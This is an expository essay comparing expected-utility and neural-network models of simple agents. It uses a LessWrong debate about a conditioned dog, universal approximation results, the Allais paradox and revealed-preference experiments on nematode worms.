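# Expected-utility models and neural-network models of simple agents

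## Two ways to model a dog that stops barking

In decision theory and the sciences of behaviour, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. People, dogs and worms are agents, and thermostats are too, on a generous reading. Researchers commonly use one of two descriptions to predict or explain what a simple agent does. The first, from economics and decision theory, treats the agent as a chooser that estimates what each action would lead to, ranks the results, and takes the action that comes out best. The second, from neuroscience and cognitive science, treats it as a network of connected units in which a stimulus at one end produces an action at the other, and the strengths of the connections determine which action it is.

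Both descriptions can apply to the same animal at the same time, so it is not obvious that they compete. In 2009, several commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued about whether they do, using the example of a dog that stops barking because barking gets it hurt. The exchange was informal and at times impatient, but its few dozen short comments include many of the claims that people make for and against each description. Evidence from several fields bears on those claims.

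### The two kinds of model

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it as a theory of how people should make decisions, and adds that classical economics often uses it to describe how people do make them. Only the descriptive use matters here, because the aim is to model the dog's behavior.

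Briggs (2014), the author of that entry, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The utility of an outcome is a number for how far the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The weight on each outcome is the probability that the act will lead to it. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility model of an agent consists of probabilities P, utilities U, and the rule that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are the agent's beliefs, which can be mistaken. For example, a dog may give a low probability to something that happens every time. The utility function U assigns numbers to outcomes so that their ranking matches the agent's choices. The LessWrong commenters mostly called the utility function "values".

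The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes neural networks as simplified models of the brain, made of many units that act as neurons and weights that model the effects of the synapses between them. In its illustration, each input unit has an activation value that represents some feature of the world outside the network. The input unit sends this value to a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit calculates its own value from what it receives and passes that on, until the signal reaches the output units. In the simplest version, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection and adds up the results, so a positive weight excites the unit and a negative weight inhibits it. When the network models an animal, some output units drive movements such as barking.

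That definition includes no reference to outcomes, probabilities or preferences. It also covers models of any size, from a single unit with one input to a simulation of every neuron in a brain. This looseness caused much of the trouble in the LessWrong exchange.

### Wei Dai's question

The thread began when Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, asked the more general question of why human preferences split into beliefs and values (*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, 2009). Dai observed that people treat beliefs as more objective than values, as things that can be right or wrong. Some proposals depend on that difference. The post's example was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that would work out what an ideal humanity wants. The machine would replace people's wrong beliefs with right ones but treat their values with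 much more respect.

Wei Dai first replaced the puzzle with the easier question of why expected-utility maximisation approximates human decision-making at all. One half of this question concerns the mathematical structure. The usual derivations of expected-utility maximisation all assume some form of Independence, the condition that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit someone gets. If she prefers an apple to an orange on heads when tails brings an apple, she must also prefer the apple on heads when tails brings an orange. The formula above requires Independence because it scores each outcome separately and then adds the scores.

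A commenter suggested an apparent counterexample to Independence, in which a person wants a Nintendo if the game on its way is a Nintendo game and a PlayStation if it is a PlayStation game. Wei Dai answered that the console and the game arrive in the same world. The example shows that the parts of one world can't be scored separately, but Independence concerns different possible worlds, only one of which will turn out to be real. For the dog, Independence means that the value of a painless bark does not depend on how bad a painful one would have been.

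Wei Dai thought that human preferences satisfy Independence at least approximately, but did not know why. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfectly rational agent must satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk-aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory characterises all rational preferences. Some forms of risk-aversion violate Independence.

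The other half of the question is why people have the particular division between beliefs and values that they do. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had shown that a pair of probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, and that one can then mix the pair until neither function is clearly the "beliefs". Wei Dai raised the possibility, without calling it likely, that the division people have is an accidental by-product of human evolution and not a feature of all rational minds.

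### The dog

A commenter with the username timtyler objected to the word "accidental", arguing that evolution made organisms goal-directed because those that pursue their biological goals without revising them typically leave more descendants. On this view, an animal that mixed up its beliefs and its values might revise its values in response to experience, which would be disastrous for its genes.

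Another commenter replied that animals constantly revise their values through operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often the animal does it. If somebody jabs a dog with a hot poker as soon as it barks, the dog comes to value barking less, which is useful because burns reduce its fitness. If the dog instead gets an electric shock whenever it tries to mate, it comes to value mating less, which is harmful because mating matters more to its fitness than the shocks do. On this reading, evolution has not protected the dog's values at all.

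In response, timtyler said that the two of them were using "value" to mean different things. The values that evolution built in are for food, sex, warmth and freedom from pain, and these typically stay the same for life. The dog values freedom from pain exactly as it did before, but it now associates barking with the poker, and that association is a belief.

SilasBarta, the main advocate of networks in the thread, doubted that the dog believes "barking causes pain". That belief would require the dog to represent cause and effect, and to keep a concept of the poker in memory indefinitely. A programmer might build a dog that way, but SilasBarta thought a simpler mechanism fitted neurobiology better, in which the experience weakens the connections that lead to the "barking" neuron, so that the neuron needs more activation from other causes of barking before it fires. One could describe this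 as a drop in how much the dog "should" bark, but it would remain ambiguous whether the drop was in a belief or in a value.

Psychologists have built network models of conditioning along these lines. *Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) uses one to account for "misbehavior", the tendency of some trained animals to drift into instinctive actions that get in the way of their reward. The model learns by changing its weights. It uses the same mechanism to change them in operant conditioning, where the outcome depends on what the animal does, and in Pavlovian conditioning, where one stimulus signals another. The existence of such models doesn't establish what happens inside a dog, but it does mean that SilasBarta's suggestion was an ordinary scientific hypothesis.

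### The same dog in numbers

Nobody in the thread wrote down either model, and the dispute is easier to follow with figures. Suppose that a stranger comes to the gate, which is the sort of thing that makes this dog bark. Barking is worth 1 to the dog, pain is worth −10, and silence, which never brings pain, is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability, by the dog's own estimate, that pain will follow a bark. A painless bark then has utility 1 and a painful one has utility 1 − 10 = −9, so

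EU(bark) = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−9) = 1 − 10*p*

The dog barks whenever the expected utility of barking is above 0, the value of silence, which happens when *p* is below 0.1. Suppose *p* is 0.02 before the dog encounters the poker. The expected utility of barking is then 0.8, so the dog barks. If *p* is 0.5 afterwards, the expected utility falls to −4, so the dog keeps quiet. Its utilities have stayed the same and only a belief has changed, as timtyler described.

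The network version needs one input and one output unit. The input is 1 when there is a stranger at the gate and 0 when there is not. The output unit multiplies the input by a weight *w*, and the dog barks if the result is above 0. The dog barks at strangers when *w* = 0.8 and has stopped by the time the weight falls to −4. An observer would see the same behavior under the expected-utility model.

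The two models also give the same conditions for the dog to bark again. If a second stimulus, such as a stranger climbing over the gate, adds 5 to the input of the bark unit, the total becomes −4 + 5 = 1 and the dog barks. In the expected-utility model, the stranger raises the value of barking from 1 to 6, so the expected utility is also 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1.

The two models can even agree about learning. Suppose the dog updates its belief by moving *p* a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after every painful bark, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 after every painless one. Because *w* = 1 − 10*p*, this is equivalent to moving *w* that fraction of the way towards −9 after a painful bark and towards 1 after a painless one. If the fraction is about 0.49, a single jab of the poker takes *p* from 0.02 to 0.5 and *w* from 0.8 to −4. The values −9 and 1 are the utilities of a painful and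 a painless bark, so in this toy case the network's learning rule contains the dog's utilities, although no weight represents them.

The commenter who brought up the poker gave a third account, in which the dog's value for barking changes. This account also fits the figures. If *p* stays at 0.02 and the value of barking falls from 1 to −3.8, the expected utility of barking is −3.8 − 0.2 = −4, and the dog is silent. SilasBarta noted in the thread that a change in either the utility of barking or its expected result can explain why the dog barks less. We can't tell which account is right from a record of when the dog barks at strangers, but we might be able to from an experiment that changes what an animal wants without changing what it has learned.

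### What the commenters claimed

Part of the disagreement was about what a model is for. According to timtyler, the aim is to build something that has a utility function and behaves as the animal does, then examine it to learn about the animal. Nobody expects to find a utility function inside the animal itself. Economists call this an as-if model, meaning one intended to match behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it. SilasBarta also wanted the model's parts to correspond, at least conceptually, to something in the hardware, and held that beliefs and values do not. Another commenter mentioned the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought that neuroscience would probably discard the whole picture of beliefs and desires, as chemists discarded phlogiston, rather than find a place for it in the brain.

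The more specific claims, in the order in which the sections below test them, were these.

1. Both kinds of model can fit any behaviour. According to timtyler, either can represent what an animal does to any desired degree of precision. In another branch of the thread, about thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners, timtyler extended this to every pattern of behaviour that a computer could generate. Richard_Kennaway answered that such a fit is easy to get and tautological, since one can always write down a wrapper utility function, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

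2. Neural shortcuts can make an animal's choices inconsistent. SilasBarta argued that the hardware arrives at quick, simple calculations, that these limit how many options the animal can consider, and that transitivity may therefore fail. Transitivity is the condition that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

3. Neural-network models are more accurate. The same shortcuts, SilasBarta said, skew the dog's actions in predictable ways, which a network captures and an expected-utility model misses. To timtyler this was a blanket statement that nobody was in a position to make.

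4. An observer can separate an animal's utilities from its beliefs. For timtyler the utilities are the part that stays fixed and the beliefs are the part that varies with sensory input, so anybody whose analysis yields constantly changing values has drawn the line in the wrong place. SilasBarta replied that a network has only weights, and that these do not distinguish "barking brings a jab, which is bad" from "barking is not so good". One commenter took the point down to a weight on a spring. The force in the spring carries the information that the weight is out of position, and the same force moves it back, so that belief and value are completely mixed.

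5. Networks are opaque. They are notoriously hard to understand, timtyler said, whereas a utility function tells an observer what the animal is after. SilasBarta pointed to a very small network, no more complex than a typical expected-utility model, as one that anybody could follow.

6. Exact calculation of expected utility costs too much. A dog decides to bark very quickly. SilasBarta thought that an explicit calculation over possible outcomes and their probabilities would take far too long to be a realistic account of how it does so.

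7. The more abstract description is the more useful one. Knowing that an animal likes food and sex and dislikes being hit gives all kinds of insight into its behaviour, according to timtyler, and scientists can use that knowledge now, without waiting for bigger computers and a finished neuroscience. SilasBarta granted this for people, who can do so many different things that knowing their goal narrows the field a great deal. A thermostat can do only a few things, and somebody who already knows what they are learns little more from its goal.

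### What a fair comparison requires

SilasBarta responded to the remark about food and sex by objecting that timtyler was comparing the most detailed neural network imaginable with a bare sketch of a utility function. SilasBarta did not want to defend the detailed network either, because it would need far more resources than a real brain does. One could just as easily bias the comparison the other way, by setting a tiny network against an expected-utility model in the style of updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's own proposal. As SilasBarta described it, such a model would have to compute the agent's action in every possible scenario, however improbable.

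Comparing the models by their detail also overlooks some work that the reader does. "Likes food and sex" predicts that a hungry dog will go round a fence to reach its bowl only if the reader already knows what fences and bowls are and can see the way round. RobinZ, another commenter, argued to timtyler that the utility model is simpler only if you already have a general-purpose optimiser, which in this case is you. Timtyler replied that scientists have to construct every scientific model, including networks, and that fairly simple computer programs can use utility-based models once somebody has built them. RobinZ was willing to take timtyler's word for it, if timtyler had seen it work.

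SilasBarta also objected that the sketch left out beliefs. According to timtyler, this was an advantage, because a utility-based model abstracts beliefs away. But calculating an expected utility requires probabilities, and timtyler's account of the dog depended on a change in one of them. The utilities alone (1 for barking, −10 for pain, 0 for silence) don't determine whether the dog will bark.

A fair test therefore has to meet three conditions. Both models must use the same data, so if the network gets the full history of barks and jabs, the expected-utility model must get it too. They must be similarly complex, which we can judge roughly by counting the numbers the modeller is free to choose. And each must produce its predictions by a procedure that a machine, or a person who had never seen a dog, could carry out, so that nobody's intuition fills gaps in only one of the models.

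The two models of the barking dog meet all three. The expected-utility model has four free numbers: the worth of a bark, the worth of pain, the starting value of *p* and the fraction by which it moves. The network also has four: the starting weight, the fraction by which it moves and the two values it moves towards. A simulated brain with millions of weights, adjusted until it reproduced a few dozen barks, would fail on complexity. The description "likes food and sex" also fails until someone specifies how much the dog likes each and what it believes about where to find them.

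## Whether each kind of model can represent any behaviour

The claim that either kind of model can match an animal's behaviour "to any desired degree of precision" can mean two things. It can mean that a model can reproduce a finite record, such as notes on what the dog did in forty encounters at the gate. It can also mean that a model can reproduce the dog's policy, the rule that gives its action for every history of inputs, including histories that never occur. Mathematicians have proved results of both kinds for networks. For utilities, a one-line construction covers both, but whether it should count depends on what the utilities are allowed to be about.

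### What a network can represent

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with a single layer of *n* hidden units can reproduce any record of *n* observations exactly, as long as no two of them have the same input. A record of forty encounters therefore needs at most forty hidden units. But if the dog barked at the postman on Monday and ignored him on Tuesday, and the network's inputs describe both visits identically, no choice of weights will reproduce both entries.

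A policy is harder, because an input such as the stranger's distance can take infinitely many values. The standard result here is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks that compute

G(*x*) = Σ α<sub>j</sub> σ(*w*<sub>j</sub> · *x* + θ<sub>j</sub>)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w*<sub>j</sub> is the list of weights from the inputs to hidden unit *j*, and θ<sub>j</sub> is a constant that sets how easily the unit responds. The function σ is continuous and approaches 0 for very negative totals and 1 for very positive ones, and α<sub>j</sub> is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. By the theorem, for any continuous function *f* of inputs between 0 and 1 and any margin of error above zero, some network of this form stays within that margin of *f* for all such inputs.

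A network with a single input shows why. If the weight into a hidden unit is very large, the unit's output steps from almost 0 to almost 1 at one value of the input. Suppose the loudness of a dog's bark rises evenly from 0 to 1 as a stranger's nearness rises from 0 to 1. One unit that is always on supplies 0.05, and nine others each add 0.1, switching on at nearness 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Their sum is a staircase that stays within about 0.05 of the true loudness, and a hundred units would reduce the maximum error to about 0.005.

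The staircase also explains the conditions. The function has to be continuous so that it changes very little within a narrow enough step. The inputs have to be bounded because a finite number of steps can't follow a curve that rises for ever. And the modeller must be free to use as many units, and weights as large, as the margin of error requires.

A dog either barks or doesn't, so barking is not a continuous function of distance. Cybenko handled such decisions by approximating a continuous function that falls steeply at the boundary and counting an output of at least one half as a yes. Suppose the dog barks at everybody within five metres. Some network is right about everybody within five metres and everybody beyond 5.01 metres, but may be wrong about people in the centimetre between. Hornik and colleagues covered practically any function that a modeller could meet, continuous or not. They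 showed that a network can approximate such a function with large errors as rare as one likes, where rarity depends on how often each input occurs.

These proofs show that a suitable network exists, but not how large it must be. Ten steps were enough for one input, but if we cut each of ten inputs into ten steps, we get ten billion cells. Better-designed networks may need far fewer units than that, but Cybenko strongly suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Even if suitable weights exist, a learning procedure may not find them. According to Hornik and colleagues, when a network of this kind fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a fixed relation between input and output.

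Suppose a dog barks at seven out of ten strangers, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes those seven from the other three. A network can output 0.7, but something else has to choose at random whether the dog barks. An expected-utility model also needs this random step, because it gives a single best action unless there is a tie.

### Memory

These results all concern feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. A feedforward network with fixed weights responds to the present input in the same way whatever happened earlier. The dog in the thread, however, barked at a stranger at the gate before the poker but not afterwards. The toy network with one weight reproduced this change only because a learning rule outside the network changed the weight.

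A network with fixed weights can store the past internally only if it has recurrence, meaning connections that loop back so that a unit's activity at one moment affects the network at the next. The dog's network needs just one extra unit, a memory unit that is on if a jab arrives or if it was on a moment ago, so a single jab keeps it on for good. The bark unit receives the stranger input with weight 1 and the memory unit's output with weight −2. With a stranger present, its total is 1 before the jab and −1 after it, so the dog stops barking.

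One could instead give a feedforward network the last hundred moments as extra inputs. This works for any fixed stretch of the past, but not for a history that keeps growing. After a hundred moments, the poker would no longer be among the network's inputs.

A recurrent network can reproduce a whole agent, not just a finite record of its behaviour, if the agent has finitely many internal states and possible inputs. A finite table then describes the agent, with each row giving a state, an input, the action that follows and the next state. A network with one hidden unit per row can reproduce the actions exactly, and another can reproduce the next states. If the next state is fed back as an input, the combined network will behave as the agent does indefinitely. The jabbed dog has two states (jabbed or not) and four combinations of inputs (a stranger or none, a jab or none), so its table has eight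 rows. The argument doesn't cover agents with unlimited memory, which no animal has.

### The wrapper utility function

For utilities, universality takes one line. Let π be the agent's policy, *h* a history of inputs and actions, and *a* an action. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest U does exactly what π prescribes. After a history without jabs, U is 1 for barking at the stranger and 0 for silence, and these values are swapped after a history with a jab. The same construction would work for a dog that barked only in prime-numbered minutes. Formally, this is an expected-utility model in which the outcome of an action is that the agent took it. That outcome has probability 1, so the expected utility equals the utility.

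The idea was already in the 2009 exchange, but the version people usually cite comes from Dewey (2011), *Learning what to value*, a paper about artificial agents that learn a utility function from experience. Tyler (2011), the timtyler of the LessWrong thread, linked to a draft in a newsgroup that April. In the draft, Dewey considered agents that choose actions to maximise the expected utility of their whole history. For any given agent, Dewey assigned utility 1 to a history in which every action matches what that agent would have done, and 0 to every other history. A LessWrong commenter noticed that what looked like a later version of the paper left this construction out.

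Scoring whole histories has a small drawback. Once the agent departs from the policy, the history is worth 0 whatever the agent does next, so the utilities no longer determine its action. Under the step-by-step formula they still do, because each action is compared with what the policy prescribes after the departure.

The draft argued that agents which maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. Dewey introduced the construction to explain why the draft could not show the same for agents that maximise the utility of a history. Every agent belongs to that class, so membership alone tells us nothing about how an agent will behave. For timtyler, the same fact was an attraction of the theory, since it meant that any computable agent, including a person, has a utility function.

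Richard_Kennaway, who had called such fits tautological in 2009, argued in a later discussion that finding out which action gets the 1 requires running the agent's own policy. By then the action is already known, and labelling it "1" before choosing it changes nothing, so the utilities play no part in the agent's choice and can't help an observer predict it. He compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. timtyler replied by asking why it should matter if the model contains a copy of the agent, since the model still assigns a utility to each action, takes the action with the highest one, and behaves as the agent does.

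The wrapper is a valid proof that a suitable utility function exists, which is all timtyler needed for the claim about representation. But it doesn't help with prediction. A modeller who knows the dog's whole policy can predict its behaviour without the wrapper. If the modeller has only the forty entries in the notebook, they can assign the 1s and 0s for those forty histories but don't know what to assign for a forty-first.

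A network that fits the same notebook will at least give an answer for the forty-first stranger, but the universal approximation theorems don't guarantee that the answer is good. Suppose the dog barked at a stranger two metres away and kept quiet when one was ten metres away. A network that switches from barking to silence at three metres fits both entries, and so does one that switches at nine metres. The two networks predict different behaviour for a stranger at six metres, and the theorems give no reason to trust either prediction.

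Another commenter argued that if utilities can rationalise any set of actions, then no action is irrational, and decision theory is about as useful as theology. In reply, timtyler said this was like calling a universal computer useless to scientists because it can be made to predict anything.

In this analogy, a programming language can express any computable prediction, and scientists find it useful because they can write and test particular programs in it. People don't consider it a flaw that the language can also express false predictions. A wrapper is like a program that prints the data it was given. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a universal framework must be useless, but it doesn't support any particular utility function written in that framework.

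According to timtyler, another advantage of giving every agent a utility function is that one can compare and combine them with the tools of economics. Wrappers don't allow this, because economists need to know about trade-offs, such as how much food a dog would give up to avoid a jab, and the dog's wrapper contains only 1s and 0s. Wrapping an agent also doesn't reduce the resources needed to run it, although timtyler argued that it adds very little to the length of the agent's description.

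### What the utilities range over

Some commenters looked for an agent that no utility function could fit. One suggested a machine with three states that moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Suppose that at each step it can either stay where it is or move on. If it moves because it ranks the next state higher, then

U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C)

Together these imply that U(A) > U(A), which is impossible. Giving all three states the same utility avoids the contradiction, but then staying is as good as moving, so the utilities don't explain why the machine moves. No utility function over {A, B, C} therefore accounts for the machine's behaviour.

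In response, timtyler proposed utilities that depend on the machine's current state. In state A, going to B is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and likewise for the other two moves. The machine perfectly maximises these utilities over transitions. Such utilities need not be contrived. Someone who walks round the block and ends up at home values the walk itself and has not ranked each street corner above the last.

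It is hard to know how far to widen what an agent's utilities range over. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. This is a mistake if its utilities range over goods and money, but if they range over transitions, the agent has bought three swaps that it wanted. A commenter who raised a similar case pointed out that a utility function of this kind treats the agent's errors as preferences, because it has to place a high value on whatever state the agent gets tricked into.

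Utilities that depend only on the options are too narrow, as timtyler observed. They can't express that somebody who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich would like a jam one next. Utilities therefore have to depend on the past to some extent, but if they can depend on it without limit, they fit any behaviour. A modeller who wants to test the theory, for example by looking for cycles in the choices of worms, has to decide what the utilities can depend on before looking at the choices.

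### Maximising some utility and maximising expected utility

Even an agent without any cycles may not maximise expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the difference in the 1940s. They considered preferences between gambles, each of which gives known probabilities of various prizes, and their result rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
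- Transitivity: the condition that SilasBarta thought neural shortcuts might break.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: the condition from Wei Dai's post, which for gambles means that mixing the same chance of C into A and into B doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can assign utilities to the prizes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The toy dog illustrates continuity because it is indifferent between silence and a bark with a one-in-ten chance of pain.

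Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles, which are easiest to compare as draws from a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

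Many people choose 1A over 1B, because they would rather have a certain million than risk getting nothing, and 2B over 2A, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing 1A over 1B requires

U(1) > 0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1)

Subtracting 0.89 U(1) from both sides leaves

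0.11 U(1) > 0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5)

Choosing 2B over 2A requires

0.90 U(0) + 0.10 U(5) > 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0)

Subtracting 0.89 U(0) from both sides leaves

0.01 U(0) + 0.10 U(5) > 0.11 U(1)

This is the opposite of what the first choice required, so no utilities for the three prizes can produce both choices. Within each pair in the table, tickets 12–100 give the same prize whichever gamble one picks, so by Independence they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

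These people do maximise some utility. If we assign 4 to gamble 1A, 3 to 1B, 2 to 2B and 1 to 2A, they choose the gamble with the higher number both times. But this ranking of whole gambles doesn't come from adding up the probability-weighted utilities of the prizes. The cyclic machine's moves, by contrast, don't fit any ranking of its states. In a later discussion, timtyler conceded that the wrapper does not refute somebody who says that a human maximises utility but not expected utility.

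As with the cycle, the theory can fit these choices if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps getting nothing is worse when you regret turning down a certain $1 million. Suppose the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million, 1.5 for $5 million, and −10 for nothing with regret. Gamble 1A then has an expected utility of 1 and 1B has 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.94, while 2A has 0.11 and 2B has 0.15. The usual choices, 1A and 2B, therefore both maximise expected utility.

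Unlike a wrapper, the regret model applies the same four numbers to other gambles. If this person must choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble on $5 million, the model predicts that they will accept a 3% risk of ending up with nothing (the gamble is worth 1.155) and refuse a 5% risk (0.925). If the person does the reverse, the regret model is wrong. If a modeller then invented a new kind of regret for each gamble, the model would become a wrapper.

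### What universality leaves open

Every record of behaviour is consistent with some neural network, and with some utility function if utility functions may range over histories, so timtyler was right on this point. SilasBarta's claim that networks are more accurate must therefore be about particular models of limited size, not about what the two frameworks can represent.

A particular model can fail to represent some behaviour, as the model of the barking dog shows. Although it assigns utilities to only a few outcomes, it would fit any sequence of barks and silences if the modeller could choose *p*, the dog's estimate of the chance of pain, separately for each stranger. It excludes some sequences only because *p* follows a rule under which a painless bark moves it towards 0. For example, the model cannot produce a dog that barks at one stranger, suffers no pain, and then ignores the next.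 As long as pain counts against barking, this holds for any choice of the model's four numbers, because a painless bark can only make the next bark more attractive.

The network with four free numbers can produce this behaviour. If the weight starts at 0.8 and moves 0.49 of the way towards −1 after a painless bark, it drops to about −0.08 and the dog falls silent. An expected-utility modeller could produce the same behaviour by adding another belief, for instance that strangers are dangerous, which weakens with every harmless visit. That model would have more free numbers than the network, but it would also explain the silence in a way that one could test by making a stranger threatening again.

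## Tests on worms and bees

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good animal for testing an expected-utility model, once the experimenter has fixed what the utilities may depend on. It is about a millimetre long, eats bacteria, and has only 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped. Laboratory worms of one strain are genetically identical, so experimenters can treat a plate of them almost as repeated trials of a single animal.

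Biologists already had an account of how worms reach food that didn't involve ranking foods. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model*, explain that the worm detects food-related chemicals only at its head, so it has to compare what it senses now with what it sensed a moment ago. When a smell fades, the worm makes more random turns. It also swings its head from side to side as it crawls and bends its path towards the side where the smell is stronger. These two habits seem to be enough to explain how worms move in response to chemicals. Economists have a way to test whether a worm that steers this way might still choose between foods as though it ranked them.

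### Bacteria at a price

Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and she buys four oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples. On Monday she could have bought four apples and had $4 left for more fruit, so if more fruit is always better, she must prefer four oranges to four apples. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase means she must prefer four apples to four oranges, so no utility function over amounts of fruit can produce both purchases.

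The revealed-preference test checks for contradictions of this kind, including longer ones in which a chain of purchases leads back to its start. If a set of choices contains no contradictions, some utility function accounts for all the choices. The wrapper utility function can't account for the choices of an animal that fails, because the test allows only utility functions that depend solely on the amounts of the two goods and rise with each.

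Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, gave this test to worms. The two goods were species of bacteria, and the better food was the one that makes worms grow faster. A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying the better food and the other the poorer, and the worm could swing its head freely between them. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and each contraction is called a pump. Electrodes recorded the pumps, and a camera recorded which stream the head was in.

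Pumps served as money. If a stream contains twice as many bacteria per drop, each pump brings in twice as much food, halving the food's price in pumps. The experimenters did not have to set a budget, since each pump in one stream is a pump that the worm can't make in the other. They used the share of pumps in each stream because some worms pumped much more than others. For example, if the better food has density 1 and the poorer food has density 3, a worm can get 1 unit of the better food, 3 units of the poorer food, or half a unit of the better food and 1.5 units of the poorer. On a graph, the possible mixtures form a straight line, which economists call a budget line.

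The team tested 203 worms on seven budget lines. About half of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. Each worm faced only one pair of densities, for 12 minutes, so that it would not fill up and change its preferences. Both groups did a larger share of their pumping on the better food as its relative density rose, and both did most of their pumping on the poorer food when the better one was dilute enough. Each group's average choices contained no contradictions. The team also found none in 100 million simulated data sets with the same averages and uncertainty, so sampling error is unlikely to have hidden a contradiction.

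Katzen and colleagues then fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers. If *x* is the amount of the better food and *y* the amount of the poorer food, it is

U(*x*, *y*) = (β*x*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β)*y*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number β is the weight on the better food, and ρ determines how easily one food can replace the other. If ρ were 1, the worm would do best to put all its pumps into one stream. Lower values of ρ favour a mixture, which is what the worms ate. The function fitted both groups well, and experience with the two foods raised β and ρ.

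### How easy the test is to pass

The seven-line test is easy to pass. According to Katzen and colleagues, a simulated worm that picks its share of pumps at random on every line passes 87% of the time. They therefore used a set of eleven budget lines from studies of people, on which random choices pass only 6% of the time. Instead of testing worms on these eleven lines, they predicted the worms' choices from the curves fitted to the original seven, and estimated that worms would pass at least 98% of the time.

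The team's own proof shows that this prediction was almost bound to succeed. Suppose a worm never reduces the share of its pumps that it gives to a food when that food becomes relatively denser. Take any two budget lines that cross. On one of them, the better food is denser relative to the other food, and because the lines cross, it is also denser in absolute terms. The worm gives it at least as large a share of its pumps there, and each pump brings in more, so the worm eats more of it on that line. The two choices could contradict each other only if the worm ate more of the better food on the other line. With only two goods, a longer chain of choices can't be contradictory unless two of the choices contradict each other, so the worm passes the test on any set of budget lines.

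This makes the test easier than the 87% suggests. A worm that swung its head evenly and made half its pumps in each stream, whatever the streams contained, would satisfy the condition in the proof and pass every time. Its choices would maximise the product *xy*, a valid utility function, even though it ignored the food. The 87% also applies to a single random choice on each line, whereas the team tested averages. If every worm chose at random, the average of enough worms would be close to one half on every line, and a steady half always passes. We know the real worms responded to the food because their shares changed with density, and the lack of contradictions adds little to that evidence.

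Each worm faced only one pair of densities, so the test also can't show whether any individual worm is consistent. It compares the choices of some worms on one line with those of other worms on another, and a group's average can be consistent even if its members are not.

The fitted curves reveal something else about the two descriptions. Katzen and colleagues described the worms' behaviour by the share *f* of pumps that went to the better food:

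*f*(*r*) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*r* − *r*₀)/*k*</sup>)

Here *r* is the logarithm of the better food's density divided by the poorer food's density, *r*₀ is the value at which the worm splits its pumps evenly, and *k* determines how gradually the share changes. This formula describes how the worm divides its time between the streams, and it contains no utilities. But a worm that maximises U makes its pumps in the ratio

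(pumps in better food) / (pumps in poorer food) = (β / (1 − β))<sup>1/(1 − ρ)</sup> × (density ratio)<sup>ρ/(1 − ρ)</sup>

and the formula for *f* gives exactly this ratio when *k* = (1 − ρ)/ρ and *r*₀ = (1/ρ) log((1 − β)/β). With β = 2/3 and ρ = 1/2, for instance, the ratio of pumps is four times the ratio of densities. Such a worm makes four pumps in five in the better food when the densities are equal, and splits its pumps evenly when the poorer food is four times as dense. We can say that it maximises U, or that it biases its head swings by a fixed rule. Each description has two free numbers, and they make the same predictions for every pair of densities, just as the two models of the barking dog did.

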